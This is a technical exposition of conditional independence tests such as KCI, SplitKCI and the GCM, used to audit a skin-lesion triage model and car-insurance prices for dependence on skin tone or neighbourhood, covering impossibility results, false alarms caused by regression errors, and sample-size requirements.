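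The GCM is nearly a special case of KCI, as He and colleagues show. With linear kernels on Ŷ and A and a constant conditioning kernel, KCI estimates the square of the average residual product, while the GCM estimates the average itself and divides it by its variability. For vectors, KCI sums the squares and the GCM takes the maximum. The GCM is zero for the eight images because their average residual product is zero.

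Scheidegger and colleagues proposed a weighted version that multiplies each product by a function w(Z). If w were +1 for small lesions and −1 for large ones, the products would sum to 0.8 instead of cancelling. The weights have to be chosen in advance or come from other data, because picking them after seeing the table would invalidate the p-value.

### Computing cost and large samples

KCI compares every photograph with every other, so an audit of n photographs needs n × n matrices. For 3,000 photographs, each matrix has 9 million entries and takes about 72 megabytes. For 100,000 photographs, each would have 10 billion entries and take 80 gigabytes. Inverting a matrix or finding its eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the sample multiplies the time by eight. Once the matrix of the mᵢⱼ has been computed, each round of the wild bootstrap takes only n² operations.

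An audit runs only a few tests, and an ordinary computer can easily run one with 2,000 cases. Much of the literature describes KCI as computationally prohibitive because its subject is causal discovery, in which an algorithm may run a very large number of tests to work out how variables influence one another. For example, *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) calls KCI infeasible for its experiments with 20 variables and 2,000 cases.

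For larger samples, the main approximation replaces each kernel with a short list of random features. For a Gaussian kernel on one number, each feature has the form

√(2/D) · cos(νz + b),

where D is the number of features, the frequency ν is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and b is a random angle. The inner product of two such lists approximates the kernel, and the approximation improves as D grows. With 100 features, 100,000 photographs require a table of 10 million numbers instead of 10 billion, and the regression on Z involves inverting a 100 × 100 matrix. The time grows in proportion to n.

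*Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery* (2017) introduced two tests of this kind, the Randomized Conditional Independence Test (RCIT) and the Randomized conditional Correlation Test (RCoT). In its simulations, both were about as accurate as KCI. RCIT attaches Z to one of the variables, as the original KCI test does, while RCoT omits this step. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) notes that the two usually perform similarly. They would perform differently on a model that behaved like the eight-image example, because RCoT tests only the average covariance over Z. It cannot detect a bias that reverses between small and large lesions, however many photographs are used. RCIT is the safer choice for an audit because an auditor also wants to find opposite biases in different groups of patients.

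Tests based on random features require choosing the number of features. *Fourier Feature Methods for Nonlinear Causal Discovery* ran RCIT with 100 features for the conditioning set and 5 for each of the other variables. Its own test, FFCI, used 50 for the conditioning set and 10 for each of the others. FFCI also adds a feature map for categories, so it can handle discrete and continuous variables together, such as body site and diameter in an audit's conditioning set. However, a handful of random features may be too few for a vector of class scores, and a different random draw can change the p-value. An auditor should fix the number of features and the random seed before looking at the results.

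## When a guarantee against false alarms is possible

The usual p-values for the KCI test are approximate. An auditor who accuses a model of bias would prefer a guarantee that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever the joint distribution of scores, skin tones and covariates. This guarantee is possible for tests of plain independence, because the auditor can shuffle skin tones among all the patients. But when the test is of conditional independence given continuous covariates, any test with this guarantee has no power to detect dependence.

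### The impossibility theorem

Shah and Peters proved this for every possible test and every sample size. Consider all distributions of (Ŷ, A, Z) that have a probability density. If a test satisfies

P(reject) ≤ α whenever Ŷ ⊥ A | Z,

then it also satisfies

P(reject) ≤ α whenever Ŷ and A are conditionally dependent given Z.

An auditor could match this power by ignoring the data and rejecting 5% of models at random. Limiting the variables to a bounded range does not help, and neither does weakening the guarantee so that the worst false alarm rate only has to approach 5% as the sample grows. The result also holds for outputs and attributes with just two values, as long as Z is continuous.

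He et al. explain the reason with an example. Let Z be a standard normal variable, and let D be the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. The score and the skin tone, in suitable units, each equal D plus their own independent standard normal noise. Their correlation is about 0.89, and neither seems related to Z. They are still conditionally independent given Z, because Z determines D and the two noise terms are independent.

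Now suppose that D is a random digit unrelated to Z, which makes score and tone conditionally dependent. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so the auditor's data would look the same in both cases, and any test would reject equally often. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time in the first case therefore has at most 5% power in the second.

Recording Z more precisely would not solve the problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a short proof that shows why. Consider any population with continuous covariates in which the score depends on skin tone given Z. If we draw a billion patients from it at random and treat them as a new population, no two of them have the same Z. Fixing Z therefore picks out one patient, with one score and one skin tone, so conditional independence holds trivially in the new population.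 A test with a guaranteed 5% level must then reject at most 5% of samples from these billion patients.

But a sample of 1,000 from the billion differs from a sample of the original population only if it includes the same patient twice, and the probability of that is at most 0.05%. The test's power in the original population is therefore at most 5.05%. Using a larger intermediate population brings this limit as close to 5% as we like. This proof assumes slightly more than Shah and Peters do, because the test must also keep its false alarm rate to 5% in finite populations such as the billion patients.

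It is implausible that skin tone depends on the thirtieth decimal place of a lesion's diameter, and He and colleagues doubt that the theorem explains why these tests so often fail in practice. But the theorem does mean that every useful test must rule out some distributions by assumption, and an auditor should be able to say which ones.

### A guarantee for one distribution at a time

Most practical tests come with only a pointwise guarantee, which means that for each distribution satisfying conditional independence, the false alarm rate settles at or below α as the sample grows. The sample size this takes depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily large. For any number of photographs, such as 3,000, there may be distributions under which the test still raises false alarms more than half the time.

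The t-test of whether a mean is zero has a guarantee of this kind. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a test of the mean with the stronger, uniform guarantee has no power. The t-test will still detect any nonzero mean if the variance is finite and the sample is large enough.

Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that conditional independence has no equivalent of the t-test. For any test with a pointwise guarantee at level α and any ε > 0, there is a conditionally dependent distribution against which the test's power in large samples is at most α + ε. This rules out the general result that Zhang and colleagues stated for the KCI test, so closing the gap in their proof requires further assumptions.

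Sutherland's proof uses patterns in Z that are too fine for the test to detect. For example, lesion diameters might fall into very thin alternating bands. In odd-numbered bands, all scores and skin tones lie in the lower half of their ranges, and in even-numbered bands they all lie in the upper half. Within each band the two vary independently, so conditional independence holds. But if the bands are much thinner than the gaps between the observed diameters, the data look as if score and tone always fell in the same half for reasons unrelated to diameter. An analyst who knew where the bands were could easily tell the two situations apart, but for any test chosen in advance, some bands are too thin for the test to do so. Sutherland combines infinitely many such patterns, each rarer than the last, into a single conditionally independent distribution on which the test raises false alarms again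 and again as the sample grows.

The result still holds if the test only has to control false alarms for distributions that have continuous densities and change continuously with Z. To avoid it, the auditor would also need a fixed limit on how fast the distributions change with Z.

Sutherland also describes a test that has a pointwise guarantee and at least some power against every violation. It uses a measure of dependence, Δ, between 0 and 1. For a pair of events, such as a score above 0.7 and a skin tone darker than some value, the measure compares the probability of both given Z with the product of their separate probabilities. Δ is a weighted average of these gaps over many pairs of events and all values of Z, and it is zero exactly when conditional independence holds. The auditor computes an estimate Δ̂, chooses a threshold δ, and rejects with probability

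α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ̂/δ).

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, power in large samples approaches 100% if Δ is at least 0.1, 24% if Δ is 0.02, and 5% if Δ is zero. If an auditor lowers δ as the sample grows so that power approaches 100% against every violation, then for some conditionally independent distribution the false alarm rate comes arbitrarily close to 100% at ever larger sample sizes.

The test settles a theoretical question, but it would be hard to defend in an audit. With an estimate of 0.02, the auditor would have to decide at random whether to report that the model depends on the protected attribute. The estimate also converges at an unknown rate, so the auditor could not know whether 3,000 photographs were enough.

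### Shuffling within strata

If Z takes only a few values, a full guarantee against false alarms is possible. Suppose body site is the only legitimate covariate. The auditor shuffles skin tones among patients whose lesions are on the same site, recomputes the test statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed value, as in the exact calculation for the eight images.

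Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this test is valid for any statistic, sample size and distribution, provided the cases are independent. The auditor can therefore keep the kernel statistic and change only how they calculate its p-value. A poor choice of kernel or regression would reduce the test's power but not cause extra false alarms.

A valid test can still lack power. In the eight-image example, the observed arrangement is the most extreme possible, and its p-value is 4/36 = 0.11, so a test at the 5% level could never reject with those eight scores, whichever patients had darker skin. With six images of each lesion size instead of four, three of each six showing darker skin, there would be 20 × 20 = 400 arrangements, and the lowest possible p-value would be 4/400 = 0.01.

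*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised version whose false alarm rate is exactly α. For the eight images, the verdict would again depend partly on chance, because the test would reject conditional independence with probability 0.45 when the result is the most extreme possible (0.45 × 4/36 = 0.05).

Recording a covariate to a fixed number of digits makes it discrete, but this does not help if values rarely recur. Suppose the audit records age in days, diameter in hundredths of a millimetre and one of six body sites. With ages spanning 80 years and diameters from 2 to 20 mm, there are about 315 million combinations. If all were equally likely, the chance that at least two of 3,000 patients matched would be only 1.4%. Without a match there is nothing to shuffle, and the p-value is always 1. Kim and colleagues prove that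 the power of any valid test falls towards α if Z has equally likely categories whose number grows much faster than n⁴.

The guarantee from shuffling within strata is the easiest for an auditor of an image model to defend, because it requires no knowledge of how scores or skin tones are distributed. The method suits audits whose legitimate covariates are categories, such as body site, or whether a lesion is over 6 mm if a clinical rule treats all such lesions alike. If exact diameter is a legitimate reason for different scores, grouping lesions into wide bands brings back false alarms, because lesions in the same band still differ in diameter.

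### Shuffling among similar patients

With continuous covariates, the auditor can shuffle skin tones among patients with similar values of Z. This local permutation test is approximately valid if the distributions change slowly enough with Z. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for bands of width h. If the distribution of A changes by at most L per unit of Z, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the false alarm rate is at most

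α + L · h · √(2n).

Suppose the distribution of skin tones changes by at most 0.01 per millimetre of lesion diameter. With 3,000 photographs, bands 0.1 mm wide could raise the false alarm rate by as much as 7.7 percentage points, and bands 0.5 mm wide could raise it by as much as 39. This bound rises with the sample size because a larger sample can reveal smaller differences within a band. Kim and colleagues show that the false alarm rates of some local permutation tests do come close to 100% when the bands are too wide for the sample size. But narrow bands reduce power. To limit the loss, Kim and colleagues propose shuffling within narrow bands while computing the statistic over wider ones.

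*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) gives a better bound when the scores also change slowly with Z. If both distributions change by at most L in total variation distance per unit of Z, the excess is at most 4nL²h². With L again at 0.01 per millimetre, this is 1.2 percentage points for bands of 0.1 mm and 30 for bands of 0.5 mm. The bound improves because the paper's general bound multiplies the changes in the two distributions, so a very small change in one can compensate for a larger change in the other.

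Chen and colleagues also let the auditor form the groups after seeing the covariates, though not the scores or skin tones. The smallest useful group is a pair. An auditor could sort 3,000 patients by lesion diameter, pair neighbours, and count each pair as +1 if the darker-skinned patient has the higher score and −1 if that patient has the lower one. If there are no ties, a total beyond about ±76 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that at least 788 of the 1,500 pairs go in the same direction. This count misses opposite biases that cancel, but the auditor can choose another statistic, as long as it ignores the order of patients within each pair.

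Small groups reduce power less than one might expect. In a model with normally distributed noise, Chen and colleagues find that pairs reach about 71% of the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test, so they need roughly twice as many photographs. Groups of four reach about 87%.

The larger difficulty is finding close matches on several covariates at once. If diameter is the only covariate and the 3,000 values are evenly spread between 2 and 20 mm, neighbours differ by about 0.006 mm, and the bound on excess false alarms is negligible. If patients must also match on body site and age, a patient's nearest match might differ by 0.4 mm or nearly two years. If such a gap changes each distribution by 0.004, the bound for 1,500 pairs is

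4 × 1,500 × 0.004² = 0.096,

or almost 10 percentage points.

An auditor can reasonably argue that the mix of skin tones does not jump between lesions of 7.1 and 7.2 mm. The argument is weaker where a rule creates a boundary, for example if a screening programme invites everyone over 50 and so changes who sends in photographs. The auditor should never group patients across such a boundary. The auditor cannot confirm from the data alone that the mix changes smoothly, because no sample can rule out a pattern finer than the gaps between its values. Chen and colleagues prove that differences between neighbours shrink on average as the sample grows, but can do so arbitrarily slowly without further assumptions.

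Smoothness is harder to justify for the scores. If a model's score were an exact function of diameter, two lesions with slightly different diameters would have score distributions that do not overlap, and the total variation distance between them would be 1. Under a Gaussian kernel, the same two distributions would be nearly identical. He and colleagues therefore expect kernel regression to work in some cases where these bounds are useless, but this expectation is not a guarantee.

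### Knowing how the attribute depends on the covariates

An auditor who knows the distribution of A given Z needs neither strata nor a smoothness assumption. The auditor draws an artificial skin tone for each patient from the distribution for that patient's age, diameter and body site, repeats this for the whole sample 999 times, and recomputes the statistic each time. If conditional independence holds, the real skin tones are one more draw from the same distribution. The p-value is the rank of the real statistic among all 1,000, counting from the largest, divided by 1,000. This conditional randomisation test is valid at any sample size and, like shuffling within strata, works with any statistic.

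Berrett and colleagues showed that if the assumed distribution is only approximately right, the excess false alarm rate is at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the attributes. This distance is measured over the whole sample, so small errors accumulate. Suppose that 20% of patients have darker skin at every value of Z, but the auditor assumes 22%. For 1,000 patients the distance is about 0.56, so the bound allows a test at the 5% level to have a false alarm rate of up to 61%. This is a worst case, and many statistics would be much less sensitive, but keeping the bound small requires a very accurate assumed distribution.

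An auditor can rarely justify claiming to know this distribution for photographs that patients have sent in, because few records include skin tone and dark tones are too scarce for reliable estimates. An auditor who assigns the attribute at random does know the distribution, for example after generating synthetic lesion images and randomly choosing the skin tone of each. The test result then applies to the model's behaviour on those images, which may differ from its behaviour on real patients.

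### When the conditional mean embeddings are known

The KCI test also has a finite-sample guarantee if the auditor knows both conditional mean embeddings. He and colleagues use a version of the statistic that leaves out the comparison of each image with itself. With the true embeddings, every remaining term has an average of zero under conditional independence and cannot exceed a fixed size. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded terms can stray from its expected value, then provides a threshold. For kernels that never exceed 1, the test rejects when the statistic is above

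32 · √( log(1/α) / (n − 1) ).

The false alarm rate is then at most α at every sample size, and with Gaussian kernels the power against any fixed dependence approaches 100% as the sample grows. This does not contradict Shah and Peters, because the test only has to hold its level for conditionally independent distributions with the known embeddings, rather than for all conditionally independent distributions.

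The threshold is far too high to be useful. For 1,000 images and a level of 5%, it is about 1.75, but the true value of KCI cannot exceed 1 with these kernels, so even the strongest possible dependence would almost certainly go undetected. The threshold falls to 1 only at about 3,070 images, and to 0.1 at about 307,000. He and colleagues note that the correct threshold shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n.

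With a Gaussian kernel, knowing the embedding of A is equivalent to knowing the whole distribution of A given Z. An auditor who knows this distribution could use the same kernel statistic in a conditional randomisation test, which would be far more sensitive.

He et al. conclude from this proposition that, for kernel tests, the difficulty identified by Shah and Peters comes entirely from having to estimate the embeddings. No auditor of a deployed image model knows these embeddings. The embedding of the scores, for example, depends on the full range of photographs that patients with a given age, diameter and body site might send. An auditor who reports an ordinary KCI p-value therefore assumes that the estimated embeddings are accurate enough, and has to support that assumption with evidence about the regressions.

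## False alarms caused by errors in the conditional mean embeddings

If the regressions for the score and the skin tone both miss part of the effect of lesion diameter, both sets of residuals still depend on diameter, and the KCI test can reject conditional independence even though the model's scores satisfy it.

### How two small errors produce a false association

Let Δ_A(z) = μ_A(z) − μ̂_A(z) be the part of the attribute's embedding that the regression misses, and let Δ_Ŷ(z) be the same for the score. The estimated residuals are

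r̂_A = r_A + Δ_A(Z) and r̂_Ŷ = r_Ŷ + Δ_Ŷ(Z).

Suppose that conditional independence holds and that the auditor fits both regressions on images kept apart from the test. Multiplying the two estimated residuals gives four terms. Three of them contain a true residual and average zero at every value of Z. The fourth, Δ_Ŷ(Z) ⊗ Δ_A(Z), does not. Pogodin and colleagues show that the statistic therefore converges to

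B = E[ k_Z(Z, Z′) · ⟨Δ_Ŷ(Z), Δ_Ŷ(Z′)⟩ · ⟨Δ_A(Z), Δ_A(Z′)⟩ ]

instead of zero. B cannot be negative, because it is the squared size of an average. It is usually positive, because regression errors tend to change gradually with Z. Patients with similar covariates then have similar errors, and these are the pairs to which the conditioning kernel gives the most weight.

The standard ways of setting the rejection threshold assume that the embeddings are exact, so the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The wild bootstrap makes the same assumption. Its random sign flips destroy the shared trace of Z left by embedding errors along with any real dependence, so the trace counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. He et al. conclude that if the regressions stay fixed while the test set grows, the statistic will almost surely exceed the threshold, which means that adding test images makes a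 false alarm more likely.

An example with one covariate shows how small the errors can be. Let z be lesion diameter, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The expected skin tone is 0.5z and the expected score is 0.25z, in arbitrary units. Independent noise with standard deviation 0.3 for the tone and 0.2 for the score is added to these, so conditional independence holds. The penalty in the regressions shrinks both predictions by a fifth, to 0.4z and 0.2z. The residuals are then 0.1z plus noise for the tone and 0.05z plus noise for the score, and their correlation is

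(0.1 × 0.05) / √( (0.1² + 0.3²) · (0.05² + 0.2²) ) = 0.005 / 0.065 = 0.077.

Both regressions would look good to an auditor. The first explains 71% of the variance in skin tone, when a perfect regression would explain 74%. The second explains 59% of the variance in scores, out of a possible 61%.

With linear kernels on the score and tone and a constant conditioning kernel, B is 0.005² = 0.000025. If z and the noise are normally distributed, the threshold at the 5% level is about 0.0165/n, which is below B when n exceeds about 660 images.

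| Test images | False alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 99% |

With 1,000 images, the auditor would wrongly report dependence for this model in two thirds of audits. The auditor could not recognize these false alarms from the p-values, since a real dependence with a correlation of 0.077 would produce much the same ones.

The increase in false alarms depends on the product of the two regressions' errors. With 1,000 images, halving both errors reduces the false alarm rate from 67% to about 10%. Halving only one reduces it to about 24%, and removing one brings the rate back to 5%, however inaccurate the other regression is.

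With a constant conditioning kernel, errors with different shapes can cancel. If the errors were 0.1z for the tone and 0.05(z² − 1) for the score, their product would average zero over all patients, and the GCM would not produce excess false alarms in large samples. But the product is nonzero at most individual diameters, so a conditioning kernel that compares only lesions of similar size would pick up these errors. The auditor needs such a kernel to detect biases that reverse between small and large lesions.

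### How accurate the embeddings have to be

The threshold is correct in large samples only if B shrinks faster than 1/n. He et al. derive this condition and a similar one for the variance of the statistic. With exact embeddings, the statistic's random variation under the null hypothesis shrinks like 1/n. Regression errors add variation that shrinks only like 1/√n, and the wild bootstrap does not reproduce this added variation. B is at most about the square of the product of the two errors, so both conditions hold if that product shrinks faster than 1/√n.

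Linear regression meets this requirement easily when the true relationships are linear. Its error shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of training images, so the product of two such errors shrinks like 1/m. Conditional mean embeddings are much harder to estimate because the regression has to predict infinitely many features without assuming the form of any relationship. Pogodin and colleagues cite a best-case error of order m^(−1/4) for the kernels that can detect every kind of dependence. In the hardest problems, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

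The error is of order m^(−(β−1)/(2(β+p))). Here β lies between 1 and 2 and is higher when the true embedding changes more smoothly with Z, while p lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when a few features of the kernel on Z account for most of the variance.

Pogodin and colleagues prove that the wild bootstrap is valid in large samples if the kernels are bounded, the auditor fits the embeddings on held-out data, and both training sets grow faster than n^((β+p)/(β−1)), where n is the number of test images. The table shows three cases.

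| β and p | Error shrinks like | Training images needed to halve the error | Training set must grow faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, p close to 0 | m^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | n² |
| β = 2, p = 1 | m^(−1/6) | 64 times as many | n³ |
| β = 1.5, p = 1 | m^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as many | n⁵ |

Even in the best case, an auditor who doubles the test set should more than quadruple the training set. These exponents describe only growth, so an auditor cannot use them to determine whether 3,000 training images are enough for 1,000 test images. They are also probably stricter than necessary, because the proof bounds the error of each embedding separately, whereas the condition on B involves only the product of the two errors. If both errors shrink like m^(−1/4), the product shrinks like 1/√m, and a training set that grows somewhat faster than the test set should be enough.

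An auditor with 4,000 photographs of known skin tone might therefore do better to use 3,000 for the regressions and 1,000 for the test than the reverse. The test has less power with fewer photographs, but its rejections are more trustworthy because the regressions are more accurate.

### Why a separate test set is not enough

Splitting the sample, so that the regressions use some images and the test uses others, prevents the regressions from fitting the noise in the test images, so three of the four terms in the product average zero. It does not remove the fourth term, which depends only on Z, because the regressions make the same errors at the Z values of new images. In the example above, the residuals contained 0.1z and 0.05z even though every test image was new.

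Fitting the two regressions on separate sets of images does not remove the term either, because a penalty flattens both curves in the same places whichever images the auditor uses, such as at sharp bends and in the sparse region of very large lesions. Even purely random errors, with signs that varied from one training set to the next, would not cancel, because B squares their product. A spurious covariance of −0.005 therefore does as much harm as one of +0.005.

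He and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with three covariates, 200 training cases and 200 test cases. One variable followed the cosine of a covariate and the other the exponential of a covariate, each with a little noise. When both variables depended on the same covariate, the test raised false alarms in 21% of runs at a nominal level of 5%. When they depended on different covariates, the rate was 10%, because the two errors were functions of unrelated quantities and coincided less often. Each rate comes from 100 runs and has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both rates are above 5%.

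This is a problem for audits because the covariates an auditor most needs to include in Z are those that influence both the score and the mix of skin tones. If diameter affects only the score, age is related only to skin tone, and diameter and age are unrelated, leaving out either one would not create a false association. But if diameter affects both the score and the mix of skin tones, the auditor has to include it, and any errors in the two regressions on it will coincide.

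These tests used the conditioning kernel that gave the strongest signal on the training data. Choosing the kernel this way can increase false alarms. In a related simulation with one covariate and 200 test cases, He and colleagues varied the kernel's lengthscale. With 1,000 training cases, false alarms stayed under control at every lengthscale. With 200 training cases, they rose sharply over a range of lengthscales, and choosing the strongest signal tended to select a lengthscale from that range because the kernel adapted to the regression errors. They saw a similar sensitivity to regression quality in photographs of faces.

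Both groups of researchers centre the matrices of residual similarities, a partial remedy that takes little computation. Centring subtracts the average residual, which removes a constant error, such as a prediction that is 0.05 too low at every diameter, but not an error of 0.1z, which already averages zero.

### SplitKCI

Pogodin and colleagues designed a modified test, SplitKCI, to reduce the bias. It relies on the fact that only one of the two regressions has to be right. For an audit, it makes sense to choose the regression of the score. Let ω(Z) be any function of the covariates, good or bad, that stands in for the attribute's embedding, and define

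C_ω = E[ (φ(A) − ω(Z)) ⊗ φ(Z) ⊗ (φ(Ŷ) − μ_Ŷ(Z)) ].

C_ω is the same for every choice of ω because, at a fixed Z, ω(Z) is a constant multiplying a score residual whose average is zero. Setting ω to zero gives CIRCE with the roles of score and attribute exchanged, and setting it to the true embedding μ_A gives KCI. When the score regression is imperfect, however, a good ω still helps, because it reduces the other factor in the product of errors.

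SplitKCI uses two such functions, ω₁ and ω₂, and estimates the inner product of C_ω₁ and C_ω₂. In the statistic, the inner product of the attribute residuals of cases i and j becomes

⟨φ(aᵢ) − ω₁(zᵢ), φ(aⱼ) − ω₂(zⱼ)⟩,

and the auditor averages this with the version in which ω₁ and ω₂ trade places.

The first remedy is to fit ω₁ and ω₂ on different halves of the training data. The error of a ridge regression has a systematic part, which the penalty causes in every training set, and a random part, which varies between training sets. Ordinary KCI uses the same fitted regression for both cases in a pair, so the random part is multiplied by itself and adds to the bias. In SplitKCI, the random parts come from independent halves, so their product averages to zero. The systematic part remains and is slightly larger because each regression has half as much data. This remedy would not have helped in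 the worked example, where the errors came entirely from the penalty.

Pogodin and colleagues prove upper bounds on the bias of KCI and SplitKCI. The KCI bound contains a constant of more than 5,000, and the corresponding constant in the SplitKCI bound is 2. They caution that the constants are probably not tight, so the real improvement is likely to be much smaller than this ratio.

The second remedy is to use more data to train the regression that must be accurate, here the regression of the score on Z. Photographs with known skin tone are scarce, but this regression does not need skin tone. The auditor can run the deployed model on any number of photographs for which age, diameter and body site are known, and use the resulting scores as training data. In the worked example, reducing the error in the score regression from 0.05z to 0.005z would lower the false alarm rate with 1,000 test images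 from 67% to about 6%.

The extra photographs have to resemble the test photographs in everything that affects the score at a given Z. If they came from a hospital archive and were taken with better cameras than patients own, the regression would learn how the model scores sharp images and would be systematically wrong for blurred ones. A different mix of skin tones matters less. If conditional independence holds, the distribution of scores at a given Z does not depend on skin tone, so using an archive of mostly light-skinned patients would not by itself bias the regression.

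The third remedy is to use a simpler kernel for the attribute's regression. A regression with a small number of features converges faster than one that can fit any curve, and ω doesn't have to be exact. Pogodin and colleagues choose among Gaussian and polynomial kernels by leave-one-out error. The score regression still needs a fully flexible kernel, because the validity of the test depends on it.

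Their simulations compare the tests with 100 or 200 test cases and up to ten times as many training cases. In the first simulation, Z was a random point on a circle, and each of the other two variables was Z plus a little noise. When only one regression received extra data, KCI raised too many false alarms, while SplitKCI's false alarm rate fell to the 5% level fastest among the kernel tests. Both detected nearly every real dependence. But the GCM did as well with only 100 training cases, so there was no reason to use a kernel test on a problem this simple.

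The second simulation squared the noise in one variable, so correlation could not detect the dependence. The GCM kept its false alarm rate near 5% but almost never detected the dependence, while both kernel tests usually did. SplitKCI raised fewer false alarms than KCI, although its rate fell to 5% only when both regressions received more data. As training data increased, both kernel tests missed slightly more real dependences. Pogodin and colleagues explain that the tests had been rejecting partly because of bias, which had inflated their apparent power.

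In the third simulation, the two variables depended on the direction of Z but not on its length, a pattern that one of the polynomial kernels could represent directly. With only Gaussian kernels and extra data for one regression, neither KCI nor SplitKCI brought its false alarm rate down to 5%. When the kernel was selected from several by leave-one-out error, only SplitKCI did. SplitKCI is therefore the better default for an audit, although it has slightly lower power and still raised too many false alarms with 40 covariates.

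### Car insurance in four states

The best-known audit data for these tests concern prices instead of images. In 2017, ProPublica reported that minority neighbourhoods in the United States paid more for car insurance than white neighbourhoods with the same risk, based on prices from several insurers in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Here the output Ŷ is the price, the attribute A is whether a neighbourhood counts as minority, and Z is the risk, with the driver's other characteristics held equal. A neighbourhood counts as minority if it is more than 66% non-white in California and Texas, or more than 50% in Illinois and Missouri.

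Nobody knows whether the real prices satisfy conditional independence, so a rejection could be a discovery or a false alarm. Polo, Sun and Banerjee (2023), in *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases*, therefore constructed data that do satisfy it. They divided the risk values into 20 clusters and shuffled the prices within each cluster, separately for each company and state. A shuffled price depends on risk only through the cluster, and not at all on the neighbourhood, so conditional independence holds and any rejection is a false alarm.

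On these shuffled data, Pogodin and colleagues found that KCI and SplitKCI rejected close to the intended 5% of the time, while CIRCE was slightly less accurate. The check is useful but indirect, because shuffling also changes the regression problem. The expected price becomes a step function with 20 levels, and the noise around it includes all the price variation within a cluster. Regressions that are accurate enough for the shuffled prices may not be accurate enough for the real ones.

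Polo and colleagues also introduced the Rao-Blackwellized Predictor Test (RBPT), which is designed to tolerate some error in the models it relies on. On these data, it starts with a model that predicts the price from both neighbourhood and risk. The test then averages the model's predictions over the types of neighbourhood found at each level of risk, which gives a second prediction that depends only on risk. If the first prediction is more accurate, the neighbourhood carries information about the price that risk does not. The averaging requires the distribution of neighbourhood types at each level of risk, but a variant called RBPT2 uses a second regression instead.

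On the real prices, RBPT and RBPT2 rejected conditional independence in Illinois, Missouri and Texas but not in California. KCI, SplitKCI, CIRCE and the GCM rejected it in all four states.

Pogodin and colleagues trace the disagreement to a bias in RBPT2 that works in the opposite direction from KCI's. Let g be the prediction from neighbourhood and risk, and h the prediction from risk alone. Under conditional independence, the neighbourhood adds nothing, so any difference between g and h is an error in g. This error makes g less accurate than h, and the average difference in squared error, which should be zero, becomes

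−E[ (g − h)² ].

The test rejects only when g is clearly better, so it is biased toward rejecting too rarely. On the shuffled data, RBPT2 did raise false alarms less than 5% of the time. Since g and h are both known, the auditor can estimate this bias and add it back. The corrected test rejected conditional independence in California too.

This makes it likely that the original RBPT2 missed a real association there, but the case against California's insurers still has two weaknesses. The correction assumes that the second regression is accurate and has much more data than the first. The researchers also tested the shuffled data one company at a time, whereas they tested the real prices with all companies merged. Merging makes the test set larger, and with regression errors of a given size, a larger test set produces more false alarms. A false alarm rate of 5% for individual companies therefore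 does not show that the rate was also 5% for the merged data. An auditor who uses the shuffling check should run it at the same sample size as the real test.

*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) returned to the same data with a test that processes cases in batches. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on each new batch, with a payoff that should average zero or less under conditional independence. At the 5% level, it rejects if the stake ever reaches 20. If the bets are fair, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the auditor continues.

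Regression errors bias the bets towards rejection. He and Sutherland prove a bound on the resulting unfair gain per batch, and one of its terms is again the product of the two regression errors. These gains compound, so if the bound allows an unfair gain of 1% of the stake per batch, the limit on the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14% after 100 batches.

He and Sutherland's test raised few false alarms on shuffled prices in any of the four states. Two rival sequential tests, DAVT and EC2ST, had false alarm rates close to 100%. Both had to estimate the distribution of prices at each level of risk, although their theory assumes this distribution is known exactly. A third rival, e-CRT, controlled false alarms better but rejected less often on the real prices. He and Sutherland call the rejection rate on the real prices "power", which is correct only if the association is real.

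A majority vote across companies decided the result for each state, which hides false alarms at individual companies. In a state with 11 insurers, if each company's test had a false alarm rate of 20% and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time. The low false alarm rates for whole states are therefore weak evidence that the test would be reliable in an audit of a single insurer or a single image model.

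## What a test that finds nothing can support

Suppose the regressions are accurate, the false alarm rate really is 5%, and the kernel test on the urgency scores returns a p-value of 0.40. The health service wants to announce that its model treats all skin tones alike. Whether the result supports that announcement depends on how often the test would miss a disparity that matters, which the p-value does not show.

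### How many photographs a small gap requires

Suppose one patient in ten has darker skin, and at every value of Z the model scores these patients 0.02 lower on average. Scores vary around their expected value given Z with a standard deviation of 0.2, and Z does not predict skin tone. Coded as 0 or 1, skin tone has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the correlation between the two sets of residuals has size

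0.02 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.03.

Even a gap of 0.02 can matter. Suppose scores at some value of Z are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and patients who score above 0.7 see a dermatologist within days. The gap lowers the share of darker-skinned patients above the cut-off from 15.9% to 13.6%, so about one in seven of those who would have had a rapid appointment no longer get one.

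To detect a correlation of 0.03 with 80% power at the 5% level, a correlation test needs about

((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.03)² ≈ 8,700 photographs,

where 1.96 is the rejection threshold and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power. With 1,000 photographs, only 100 show darker skin. The estimated gap then has a standard error of 0.021, slightly more than the gap itself, and the power is about 16%.

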